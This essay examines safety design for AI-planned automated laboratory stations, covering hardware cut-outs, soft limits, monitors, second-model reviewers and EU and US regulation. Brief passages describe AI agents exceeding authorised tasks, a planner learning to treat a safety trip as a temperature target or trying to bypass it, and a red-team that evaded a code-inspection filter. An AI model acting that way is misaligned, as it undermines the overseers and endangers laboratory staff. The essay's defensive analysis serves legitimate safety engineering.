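A reviewed driver could still contain the Fahrenheit mistake, and every command would then repeat it. Ren and colleagues allow a coding agent to help revise drivers between experiments, with a new review before use. If the same AI model wrote the driver and later planned the experiment, one misunderstanding of the heater's units could affect both. A reviewer who measures the heater's temperature is more likely to find the mistake than one who only reads the code.

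The messaging system can store commands in a queue for long tasks. A laboratory using such a queue should give each heating command an expiry time. Otherwise a driver that reconnects after an hour might start heating a vessel that somebody has since opened.

PUDA also lets an agent reset a device if the driver offers a reviewed reset command. Without this, staff might have to return at night to deal with errors. Vescovi and colleagues quote error rates between one in 50 and one in 500 samples from earlier materials experiments, so a laboratory that handles 100 samples a day would have between two errors a day and one every five days. Argonne's system makes "reset" one of the six operations that every instrument's node provides.

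A "reset" can mean reconnecting a camera or clearing an over-temperature trip. An agent that clears a trip and carries on would repeat what the staff at J-PARC did with their alarms, and it could do so within seconds. The engineer who writes the driver decides which resets to offer. A reset for lost communication is usually reasonable, but the reset for the safety cut-out should be a physical button on the station that no driver can trigger.

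Ren and colleagues do not claim that PUDA makes every command safe. They leave device-specific constraints to the driver, validator, interlocks, laboratory procedures or human review, and suggest human approval before an agent heats a reactor or applies a voltage. These safeguards are not interchangeable. If a triac shorts, a driver or validator cannot stop the current through it, and the person who approved the command may not be there to intervene.

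Two other systems from 2026 also put limits in software, but at different points. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulation that a plan must pass before the equipment runs it. The simulation rejects plans that would overfill containers, cause collisions or combine incompatible chemicals, using operating limits based partly on *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories. Because it tests the plan before the experiment starts, it cannot protect against a stirrer that fails halfway through.

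*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes bridge software on the robot's computer that enforces hardware limits and runs only simulations unless somebody changes its configuration. A technician must confirm the physical set-up in a window on that computer. The agent cannot reach this window through the network, so it can request an experiment but cannot declare the equipment ready. Operators can block new work during maintenance, such as when somebody opens the enclosure, without cancelling anything. This may not stop an arm that is already moving, so a door switch is still necessary.

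### What laboratories report about their protection

*The FLARE Facility* (2026) describes hardwired protection at a plasma physics experiment in Princeton. Its interlock connects the experiment's power sources to emergency stops and the doors. Trapped keys control access, and the emergency stops have duplicate contacts and their own labels to prevent confusion with other systems' buttons. The designers left out the usual emergency key behind breakable glass because people could use it to bypass the safety sequence. Anyone inside can press a button and leave within one or two seconds. The project counts these measures, together with staff training, as independent layers in its risk analysis.

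A smaller experiment may rely more on software. *Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (Karl, Diouf and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of Basel that runs unsupervised for long periods and completes about ten times as many cycles as manual operation. Its watchdog programs run in parallel with the main routines and suspend the experiment if a routine stalls. If a watchdog ran on the same computer as the routine that heats the calcium oven, one crash could stop both and leave the oven on. A hardware timer in the oven's power supply would still turn it off. A similar timer on the example station's pump could stop it after 12 minutes if a normal dose took 10.

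Most descriptions of automated laboratories cover hardware protection in much less detail than FLARE's does. The RABIT and PUDA papers do not describe a wired interlock or an emergency-stop circuit at any of the laboratories involved. Such circuits may well exist, since robot arms are commonly sold with an emergency stop, but a reader cannot tell what they disconnect or whether anyone tests them. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, deliberately covers only the risks particular to self-driving laboratories, not established concerns about laboratory automation. This scope excludes ordinary interlocks, although self-driving laboratories need them too.

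*Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers limit the risk of current demonstrations by running them conservatively. It also says that small laboratories may struggle to acquire all the engineering controls that certification requires. Few accidents are known, which may be because laboratories operate cautiously or because accidents go unreported. None of these papers gives the number of hours run, trips or near misses, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them.

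False alarms may have led some laboratories to remove protection. Wattoo and colleagues visited the Berlinguette Lab, also at the University of British Columbia, where robot arms and hotplates prepare materials. Its staff had stopped using safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms, but wanted additional safety measures. Wattoo and colleagues do not report what the sensors measured, how often they tripped, or what replaced them.

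## What an AI planner changes

AI systems controlled laboratory equipment long before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the practice to Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. Many automated laboratories still vary conditions within a fixed procedure. The AI might choose the temperature and dose, while a tested program carries out the steps.

Language models can write the procedure too. *Interoperable Natural Language Interfaces for Self-Driving Labs via Model Context Protocol* describes software that lets a model do anything from operating one instrument to designing a whole workflow. King warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

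A thermal cut-out works the same way whether a person or an AI planner chose the temperature. But the planner can change how often the cut-out has to act, which mistakes reach it, and what happens after it trips.

### Command sequences nobody has tested

An AI planner can send valid commands in orders that nobody has tried, as students did when they blew fuses on the Chicago Therac-20. That happened only when a new class started, but a planner may keep producing new sequences for as long as it explores, which is partly why laboratories use planners.

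Testing every sequence is impossible. If the example station accepts ten different commands and an experiment uses eight steps, there are 10⁸ possible sequences. Testing them at one an hour would take about 11,400 years, even without varying temperatures or doses. Most of the sequences would be harmless or pointless, but trial runs could not find all the dangerous ones.

A laboratory can reduce the number by offering the planner fewer, larger commands. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, based on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne. They say, for example, that an agent should request an image at a given place and leave the motors, shutter and detector to tested code. On the example station, a "dose" routine could start the stirrer, confirm that it was turning, and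 only then run the pump. A planner restricted to that routine could not start dosing an unstirred vessel, but it could still overfill the vessel by requesting the routine twice.

Simulation can catch some of the remaining mistakes. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes an agent that tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the agent used seven tips instead. A range check on each command would probably have missed the 0.8 mm difference.

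A simulation of the machine can also be inaccurate. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had an AI agent write recipes for a sputtering machine, which coats a surface with layers a few nanometres thick. The agent practised on an emulator first. The researchers later had to correct a note in its instructions that came from the emulator and was wrong for the real machine.

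The machine's safety checks did not model the coating process either. The layer spacing in the agent's first mirror was 20% off target, and two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the error to 0.79%. A bad mirror wastes a few hours of machine time. In a chemical reactor, a sequence that is valid for every instrument but wrong for the reaction could start a fire.

A planner might recognise such a danger itself. LabSafety Bench, a set of test questions by Zhou and colleagues, measures how well AI models identify laboratory hazards, judge procedures and choose emergency responses. Zhang and colleagues cite it in their paper on the Safe-SDL framework as evidence that models frequently miss hazards in complex situations, and conclude that laboratories need protection outside the model. Their abstract mentions an "evaluation" against the benchmark, but they report no scores and no tests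 of their own, so the paper gives little idea of how well a current model would recognise hazards.

A planner that answered every safety question correctly could still overheat a reactor whose thermometer was stuck reading 118 °C, so the reactor would still need a cut-out.

### AI agents at accelerators

Some of the most detailed accounts of AI agents operating large equipment come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software that turns a request in ordinary language into a complete plan before it runs anything. An operator can then approve, edit or reject the steps.

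*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of this software on the laboratory's Advanced Light Source. The machine's insertion devices are magnets that make the electron beam give off X-rays, and the gap in each device affects the beam. A user asked the agent to find the range of every gap over the past three days, then move each device through that range in 30 steps and back while measuring the beam's size.

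The agent found the control channels, wrote the scripts, ran the measurement and plotted the results. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, and the measurement took about an hour.

The two papers describe only protections that are in software or depend on a person. An operator had to approve every command that changed a setting. The accelerator's control software applied the same constraints to the agent as to human operators, and Osprey also lets a facility limit the range of each channel or block channels. Neither paper describes a hardware interlock, although the Advanced Light Source has separate interlocks, including the equipment protection that Berkeley Lab is splitting into small boxes, and they presumably stayed in service. The experiment went as planned, so it shows that the agent can do useful work but provides almost no evidence about what would happen after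 a serious mistake.

Operator approval works best when it is rare. An operator who approves one unusual experiment a week will probably read the plan, but one who approves forty a day may press the button out of habit, as the Tyler operator pressed the "P" key. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that oversight could become a rubber stamp as AI systems grow faster and more complex. Approval also comes before the run, so it cannot deal with a motor that sticks half an hour later.

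Du and colleagues say an agent should count as a "fallible operator", not a safety controller. They want limits on position, speed and exposure in firmware or the control software, with final authority remaining with the existing machine protection.

One of their own tools shows how gaps can arise between layers. It passes an agent's commands to a server that performs one operation at a time, so the server rejects a new setting while a scan is running. But the server cannot detect a second program that bypasses it or a person moving a motor by hand. The tool also doesn't require human approval, because its designers left that to the agent's own software. If that software doesn't require approval either, the equipment moves without review.

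Du and colleagues suggest putting a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway would let the agent read a chosen set of channels and change only those that its task requires. The agent could not lift this restriction by rewriting its own code. The restriction matters because in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding what their tasks authorised.

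### Safe-SDL's command filter

Most soft limits either accept or reject a command. Safe-SDL includes a filter that uses a control barrier function to change an unsafe command by the smallest amount that satisfies a safety condition.

On the example station, the safety margin is 150 − T, the number of degrees left before the limit. The filter requires that this margin never shrink faster than a fixed fraction of itself per second. If that fraction, the rate constant, is 0.01 per second, the reactor may warm at up to 0.1 degrees per second at 10 degrees below the limit but only 0.01 at 1 degree below.

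The reactor loses 2(T − 20) watts to the room and needs 2,000 joules to warm by one degree. The filter therefore permits a heater power of at most

2(T − 20) + 20(150 − T) watts

The first term replaces the lost heat, and the second raises the temperature. Below 120 °C the formula permits more than the heater's full 800 W, so the filter changes nothing. At 140 °C it permits 240 + 200 = 440 W, so the filter leaves a 300 W request from the planner unchanged and reduces an 800 W request to 440 W. With several controls, such as a heater and two pumps, the computer has to find the permitted combination closest to the request.

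Suppose a planner requests full power when the reactor is at 120 °C. Without the filter, the reactor passes 150 °C after 105 seconds. With the filter, its temperature is only about 139.5 °C by then, and it rises ever more slowly toward 150 °C without exceeding it.

Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes continuous measurement and control, whereas laboratory commands arrive one at a time. The difference hardly matters for this reactor because its temperature changes slowly. The filter could recalculate every ten seconds and still keep the temperature below 150 °C. The heater could push the temperature past that limit only if more than about 105 seconds passed between recalculations.

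The filter's dependence on the thermometer is a bigger problem. Suppose the reactor is at 140 °C but the thermometer reads 20 degrees low. The filter then uses 120 °C in its formula and permits 800 W. The table shows where the temperature would settle if the planner kept requesting full power and the vessel's contents neither boiled nor reacted.

| Condition | Heater power at a true 140 °C | Final temperature |
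|---|---|---|
| Thermometer correct | 440 W | 150 °C |
| Thermometer reads 20 degrees low | 800 W | 168 °C |
| Reading frozen at 118 °C | 800 W | 420 °C |
| Relay welded shut | 800 W, though the filter permits 440 W | 420 °C |

In the second row, the screen would show a steady 148 °C, apparently just inside the limit. A cut-out with its own thermometer and contactor would stop the heater at 150 °C in each of the last three rows. The filter is therefore a control function and cannot replace an independent trip.

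The filter also needs a command that can keep the reactor safe. At 150 °C the reactor loses 260 W. If the planner doses reagent at 10 mL a minute and each millilitre releases 2 kJ, the reaction gives off about 333 W, and the temperature keeps rising even with the heater off. A filter that also controlled the pump could slow the dosing in time, but it could not remove reagent already in the vessel.

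Zhang and colleagues recommend running the filter on dedicated hardware with verified firmware, which would protect it from crashes in the orchestrator. A separate thermometer would protect it from the controller's bad readings. The filter would still be harder to check than a cut-out with one sensor and one limit, because its safety depends on the reactor's heat capacity, heat loss and chemistry. If the laboratory uses both, the filter's limit should be a few degrees below the cut-out's, perhaps 145 °C. Otherwise the filter could hold the reactor at the cut-out's trip point.

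There is little evidence that the whole framework works in practice. Zhang and colleagues present a case in which an AI planner issued a command to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted a temperature spike to about 300 °C, the software rejected the command, and the planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. They call this a documented intervention, but they do not name the reaction or give measurements from the run. They state in their release note that results from deployments will come in later versions. The case is best read as an illustration of how the software is meant to work.

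### More frequent demands

An AI planner can run more experiments than a person and may try more extreme conditions. If the example station runs 1,000 experiments a year and one in 200 would overheat the reactor, the cut-out is needed five times a year instead of once every five years.

An accident requires the cut-out to have failed, which happens only 0.02 times a year. If staff repair it after every accident, the accident rate therefore cannot exceed 0.02 a year, however many demands arrive. Multiplying the demand rate by the cut-out's PFD of 0.01 gives 0.05 accidents a year, which is too high. The limit of 0.02 is still ten times the earlier rate of 0.002.

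The actual rate depends on whether a demand or the yearly proof test comes first after the cut-out fails. With five demands a year at random times, a demand comes first about 80% of the time.

| Demands per year | Demand rate × PFD | Accidents per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 140 years |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 60 years |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50 years |

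A laboratory with twenty such stations would go from one accident every 25 years to one every three years, with no change to the hardware.

A planner that learns from its results may seek out the safety limit. If yield rises with temperature and the only penalty for overheating is a cancelled run, the planner could settle on the highest temperature that does not trip the cut-out. The cut-out would then act as part of the temperature control, and small errors in the planner's estimate would require it to act. The planner's instructions should define a trip as a failed experiment that needs investigation, not as information about where the limit is.

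At five demands a year, increasing proof tests to monthly would reduce the accident rate from 0.016 to about 0.004. Preventing most of the demands would be better, and soft limits are well suited to that.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a set of soft limits for an AI agent that adjusts a plant for drying air. Every command goes through the same program, which checks in order:

- whether the agent may change that setting in this run;
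- whether the new value is in the permitted range;
- whether a person has changed a setting recently;
- whether the change respects limits on the size of one step, on the total change per hour and over time, and on the wait between changes.

The program then writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, including those it refuses. On the example station, a range check would block a request for 210 °C. The limits on total change would stop a planner from raising the temperature by two degrees every few minutes until it reached a dangerous value. The check for recent human changes would keep the planner from undoing a technician's decision to cool the reactor.

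Suppose that 4.8 of the five yearly demands come from bad requests by the planner and 0.2 from equipment faults. If soft limits stop nine in ten of the bad requests, 0.68 demands a year reach the cut-out, and the accident rate falls from 0.016 to about 0.0055. With monthly tests as well, it falls to about 0.0006. The cut-out still has to be independent because soft limits don't prevent the 0.2 demands from equipment faults.

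Staff can also use the log of refused commands to judge whether demands on the cut-out are rising, before it has to act. If refusals jump from two a week to twenty after the laboratory switches to a new AI model, demands on the cut-out have probably risen too.

### Planners that read fault messages

Control software can hide a failed command from an AI planner as easily as from a person. Penkov and colleagues found sixteen ways the interface between their agent and the sputtering machine could fail. Several would mislead any program that relied on the machine's replies.

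The control program reported success as soon as it accepted a command. If an interlock then blocked the action, only the event log showed this. On the example station, a planner might request 120 °C and receive the reply "success" while the cut-out was tripped. When the temperature fell, the planner might request 140 °C to compensate. Once somebody reset the cut-out, the reactor would start heating towards 140 °C.

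The control program accepted a badly formatted command to turn on a power supply but neither executed nor logged it, so the caller had reason to believe that the supply was on. Losing an "off" command in the same way would be more dangerous.

An "abort" command returned immediately, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds, and a message box that someone had to click could delay it further. A planner that sent a robot arm to collect the sample as soon as the command returned would reach a machine that was still shutting down. The alarm list also kept old alarms until an operator cleared them, so a listed alarm might have ended hours earlier. A planner could stop for a problem that no longer existed, or dismiss a new alarm as an old one.

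Penkov and colleagues recommend following every command with a second call that reads the equipment's actual state. For the heater, that second call would read the current sensor in its supply cable.

An AI agent with good records can recover sensibly from faults. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes Google experiments with dye and water in which a communication failure interrupted one run during the last of four dyes. The software had stored the contents of every container, so the run resumed there without repeating the other three. In another run, a plate reader reported an error after the pipetting was finished. The agent removed the plate, calibrated the empty reader and completed the measurement.

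Diagnosis was harder. In an earlier run the agent noticed that each dilution step was too weak, often about 1.5-fold instead of twofold, and suspected poor mixing, which was partly right. A human operator watched the video and found that the pipette was working at the very bottom of the wells, so it left dense dye behind and some tips pressed against the floor and became blocked. The agent's explanation fitted the measurements but would not have led anyone to the blocked tips.

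Instruments can also mislead a planner without reporting a fault. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the planner's records did not match the substance it was working with.

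Whether a planner should continue depends on what could go wrong if its diagnosis is mistaken. Osprey responds to errors by retrying a limited number of times or making a new plan, which is reasonable when a database search fails. Letting an agent resume an interrupted run with coloured water was also reasonable. After a cut-out trips on a heated reactor, the planner can collect the readings and suggest a cause, but a person should inspect the station before resetting it.

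### Physical trials with injected faults

The most direct evidence would come from breaking something on purpose while an AI planner runs a real experiment. None of the work discussed here includes such a trial, though other laboratories may have run one. The faults in the dye experiments arose on their own, and the RABIT test involved mistakes in scripts, not broken sensors or relays.

Penkov and colleagues cite a team that lets a language model write control code for a trapped-ion experiment. The team attacked its own safety filter with 1,932 scripts and found ways to evade the part that inspects code before it runs. The filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a comparison set. Penkov and colleagues say they did no such testing on their own system.

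In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose fault trials that they have not yet carried out. They would introduce slipping grippers, displaced containers, lost connections and overheating, then measure how many dangerous actions the software stops, how many safe ones it blocks, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. They note that an accident-free record means little unless the tests were challenging. They would keep the physical interlocks active in tests on hardware.

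A small version of this trial would be easy to run on the example station. An engineer could repeat the 60 °C water test of the cut-out with the planner controlling the heating, and freeze the temperature reading at 50 °C. The cut-out should trip whatever the planner does. The log would show whether the planner detected the frozen reading, kept requesting heat, or tried to bypass the trip. One run would show little, because a language model can respond differently each time, but fifty short runs would take only a week or two.

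### A second AI model as supervisor

Some designers may want a second AI model to review the planner's commands. If the planner writes a dangerous plan once in 200 experiments and the reviewer misses one in ten of these, a dangerous plan would go ahead in only one in 2,000 experiments, assuming the two models' mistakes are independent.

Different language models probably don't make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found substantial overlap between the mistakes of different models, including accurate models from different companies. Knight and Leveson found a similar overlap in separately written programs.

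Suppose that 40% of the planner's dangerous mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, such as the wrong boiling point for a solvent. The reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 46% in total. About one experiment in 430 would then go ahead with a dangerous plan, which is 2.3 a year at the station, compared with five without the reviewer and 0.5 if the reviewer's errors were independent of the planner's. The 40% is only an illustration, and the true figure will depend on the models and the chemistry.

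Both models may also rely on the same records. Du and colleagues point out that several agents repeating a conclusion from one logbook entry do not corroborate it. Similarly, two models do not corroborate a temperature if both get it from the same thermometer and its reading is stuck.

A reviewer that works differently from the planner would share fewer of its mistakes. The simulation that compared 72.0 mm with 71.2 mm used simple arithmetic and stored dimensions, so it was unlikely to repeat a language model's misunderstanding. A second model can still be worth having after such checks, since halving the number of dangerous plans reduces the demands on the cut-out, but it cannot replace the cut-out.

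### Hazards without a fixed threshold

The strongest argument for AI monitoring is that it could catch hazards that no single sensor can detect in time. Suppose one workflow empties a bleach solution into a shared waste bottle, and another is about to add acid. Every temperature, volume and pressure is normal. When the liquids mix, they release chlorine, and a gas detector can react only after some of it has escaped. A model that reads the recipes, the inventory and the queue could stop the second workflow before it adds the acid.

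Ordinary software can do this for known combinations, as the simulation in the dye experiments does. But somebody has to write the rules, and a research laboratory may use substances that nobody has listed. A language model might identify a new compound as similar to one that reacts violently with water. It might also detect from a camera image that a clear solution has turned cloudy, or link a technician's note about a leaking valve to a run planned for that night.

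Nobody knows how often current models would catch such hazards on a working station. A model used as a monitor also depends on accurate records. If somebody refilled an unlabelled bottle with a different chemical and didn't update the records, the model would assess the wrong chemical.

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. If five of the station's 1,000 yearly runs are dangerous, and a monitor catches four of them but also stops 2% of the safe runs, staff will see about 20 false alarms and four real ones each year. They may start approving every stopped run without reading the reason. Each alarm should therefore list the substances or steps that triggered it, so that a chemist can check them in a minute or two.

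Like CERN's software interlock, the monitor should be able to stop a run but never to allow one that another safeguard has blocked. On the example station, the monitor could control one extra contact in series with the pump's supply. Even if it missed every hazard, the other safeguards would work as before, as long as nobody had removed the gas detector because the monitor seemed to make it unnecessary.

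## What laws and standards require

An AI monitor that can stop the dosing pump performs a safety function, and few laws or standards forbid using software for that purpose. Most describe what must not happen after a fault and let the designer choose between a relay and a program. Many apply only to companies that sell equipment, so they may not cover a laboratory that builds a station for its own use.

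### The US rule for X-ray cabinets

US law requires one of the two interlocks on each door of an X-ray cabinet to physically disconnect power to the generator, without relying on any moving part except the door. The Code of Federal Regulations counts rigid hardware fixed to the door as part of the door, so a bar that pulls a connector apart would probably qualify. A door switch that releases a contactor would not, because the contactor has moving contacts, which can weld together.

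The text does not exclude software from the other interlock, as long as no single component failure disables both. Software can therefore supplement the physical break on a door but cannot replace it. Access panels, which need a tool to open, require only one interlock, which does not have to be a physical break.

The rule leaves out much of the X-ray equipment in laboratories. It exempts systems designed exclusively for microscopic examination of material, and lists X-ray diffraction, spectroscopic and electron microscope equipment as examples. Diffractometers, which identify crystals, are among the X-ray instruments a materials laboratory is most likely to automate.

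The rule also applies to manufacturers, not users. According to the FDA's *Compliance Guide Cabinet X-Ray Systems*, a manufacturer must certify a cabinet before selling it in the United States. Modifying a certified cabinet counts as manufacturing if the change affects a feature the rule covers and the person making the change is in the business of making, assembling or modifying such cabinets. A company in that business would have to recertify a cabinet after cutting an opening for a robot arm. A university group that cuts the same opening in its own cabinet is probably not in that business, so the change would fall under state radiation rules and the university's safety office.

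### Standards for instruments and robots

For most other laboratory instruments, manufacturers use IEC 61010-1, the international safety standard for electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use. Under this standard, an interlock that protects an operator must remove the hazard before the operator can reach it and prevent anyone from restarting the hazard until the cause of the trip has gone. A single fault in the interlock must be either unlikely during the equipment's life or unable to create a hazard. Software can meet this requirement if the manufacturer shows that a dangerous fault in it is unlikely or adds a second means of protection.

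In the standard's fault tests for heaters, the tester overrides the temperature controller so that the heater stays on, and the instrument must remain safe. Only over-temperature devices that meet the standard's reliability requirements may keep working during the test. A software temperature limit in the controller would normally stop working along with the controller, so an instrument that relied on it alone should fail the test.

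Other parts of IEC 61010 cover specific equipment and hazards, including heating equipment (Part 2-010), centrifuges (2-020), automatic laboratory equipment (2-081) and machinery hazards (2-120). A certificate for one instrument does not cover the hazards that instrument creates in combination with nearby equipment.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the guards and nearby machines. The standard allows software to perform safety functions. For example, a robot's controller may limit the arm's speed and position if the safety-related part of the controller enforces the limits.

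The 2011 edition normally required these functions to reach performance level d, which means fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and to keep working after any single fault. That failure limit is a tenth of the lowest rate IEC 61511 allows anyone to claim for an ordinary control system. The 2025 edition sets levels for individual functions, with lower levels for some small, slow and weak robots.

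Neither standard is itself a law. ISO 10218 is also written for industrial environments. Whether a university laboratory counts as one is debatable, but an integrator can apply the standard there anyway.

### Software in the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, "including software", that performs a safety function and is marketed as a separate product. A laboratory's own limit-checking script is not a safety component because nobody markets it, but the requirements for control systems still apply to the machine it controls.

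Those requirements specify outcomes. A hazardous situation must not result from a fault in the control system's hardware or logic, or from an error in its logic. If one program on the example station both heated the reactor and enforced its only temperature limit, a single bug could overheat the vessel, so the design would not comply. A separate safety controller could comply even though it runs a program.

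The manufacturer must also set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if doing so could create a hazard. A driver that raised the cut-out's limit to 240 °C to match a mistyped recipe would violate this requirement.

If the state of the art cannot fully meet a requirement, the regulation says the designer must come as close as possible. That would be a weak reason for leaving out a temperature cut-out, since a mechanical thermostat is cheap and well understood.

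Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but they must involve a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to a machine with such a system built in, although the notified body then assesses only that system.

An AI monitor that kept learning from the station's runs would probably need this assessment if a company sold it as a safety component. It is less clear whether a model frozen after training would need it, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving".

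### The exclusion for temporary research machinery

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". An amendment in 2024 added emergency procedures, and another in July 2026 changed how the regulation deals with AI, but neither altered this exclusion.

EU machinery law excludes research machinery only if it is specially designed for research and intended for temporary use. A robot arm from a general catalogue is not specially designed for research, and a station that runs for ten years is hard to call temporary. The European Union has not defined "temporary" in months, but the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, which has the same exclusion, interprets it narrowly. According to the guide, the exclusion covers equipment that goes out of use when the project it was built for ends,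 but not machinery permanently installed for general research or used for routine testing.

On that interpretation, a rig for one three-year doctoral project is probably excluded, but the example station is not if it is used for one project after another. Most automated laboratories are meant to serve many projects. The guide is not binding, so a court could disagree.

### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

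The EU's AI Act has its own definition of "safety component". An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an independent assessment, or if it is a safety component of such a product. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the definition, entered into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

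A component now counts as performing a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if it is an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would create that danger.

This makes the AI planner's status uncertain. Its purpose is to choose experiments, not to protect anybody. If it requests 210 °C, the run is spoiled when the reactor has an independent cut-out, but a fire might start when the reactor has none. The cut-out could therefore affect whether the planner is legally a safety component. The definition is too new for courts to have settled this. Even if the planner is a safety component, it would be high-risk only if the machine needed an independent assessment, and most laboratory machinery probably does not.

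The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as biometrics, must meet them from 2 December 2027, and AI in products covered by EU safety laws must do so from 2 August 2028.

For machinery, most of these requirements will no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will include rules on risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Incident reports would be especially useful for automated laboratories, which have published almost no accident data.

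Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo". Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the article argues that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. This objection is fair for AI-specific matters such as training data but weaker for interlocks, because the Machinery Regulation's requirements for control systems apply from January 2027 whether or not the machine contains AI.

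The AI Act also has a research exemption, but it differs from the one for machinery. It applies to AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The European Union did not change this provision in 2026. A planner that a university wrote for its own experiments should qualify. A general-purpose commercial model does not become exempt just because a chemist uses it, and the Act's preamble confirms that other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act.

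Equipment exempt from one law may therefore be covered by the other. A permanent station with a purpose-built research planner may fall under the Machinery Regulation but not the AI Act, while a temporary rig run by a commercial model may fall under the AI Act but not the Machinery Regulation. The AI requirements due in 2028 will apply to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so it is unclear whether they will cover the permanent station's planner, to which the Act does not apply.

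### Technical guidance on AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, covers the use of AI in or near safety functions. It contains no requirements, but it classifies uses of AI by their connection to the safety function. An AI monitor that could stop the pump would be part of the safety function. A planner would probably fall into the group for AI that affects a safety function only indirectly, for example by changing how often that function has to act.

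The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. Nobody has identified methods that would be enough for Class III. A large language model would be hard to place outside Class III at present, because engineers cannot specify and check its behaviour the way IEC 61508 expects for a program.

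ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so a designer should check its current stage before citing it. A technical specification has a lower status than a full international standard, and following this one would not by itself establish compliance with EU law.

### Who is responsible for a combined station

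Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, machines arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole are themselves a machine, and anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use is its manufacturer. A laboratory that buys a robot arm, a pump and a heated reactor and connects them to one orchestrator therefore has a manufacturer's duties for the combined station, unless the research exclusion applies. It has these duties even if it never sells the station and each device already has the CE marking, by which the device's own manufacturer declares that it meets EU law.

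The laboratory must assess the risks, including those from interactions between the machines, such as a centrifuge lid closing on the arm. The stop controls must also stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The laboratory must then prepare the technical documentation, declare that the station complies, attach the CE marking and keep the documents for at least ten years.

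| What the laboratory does | Who is probably the manufacturer | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a complete machine as its instructions describe | The supplier | Little |
| Buys a bare robot arm and adds a gripper for its own task | The laboratory, for the finished machine | Whether the research exclusion applies |
| Links several machines permanently for its own use | The laboratory | Whether they form an integral whole |
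| Pays an integrator for a finished station | The integrator | Who is responsible for later changes |
| Builds a rig for one project, then dismantles it | Nobody, because the exclusion applies | How long "temporary" lasts |

A laboratory can also become the manufacturer by later making a "substantial modification", which may be physical or digital. The modification must be one that the original manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either stronger measures for stability or new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system. Replacing one AI planner with another could produce more dangerous requests without meeting these conditions, as long as the existing cut-out could handle them.

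Employers have duties even when product law does not apply. Britain's Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, which apply to universities as well as factories, require employers to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that a fault in a control system or the loss of its power cannot increase the risk. A laboratory that relied on one program for both heating and protection would have difficulty showing that it had met this duty, especially since a separate cut-out costs little.

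The United States has no general counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules require employers to guard dangerous machines and use approved electrical equipment. Custom-built equipment can count as approved if its maker finds it safe from test data, which the employer keeps for inspectors. Federal OSHA does not cover employees of state universities, although some states run their own programmes that do.

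All these rules deal with equipment, but a planner mostly changes the experiment. The EU's Chemical Agents Directive requires employers to assess the risks before a new activity with hazardous chemicals begins. It does not specify whether each recipe is a new activity when a planner devises forty overnight, or whether one assessment can cover the whole range.

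## Designing and maintaining protection for one station

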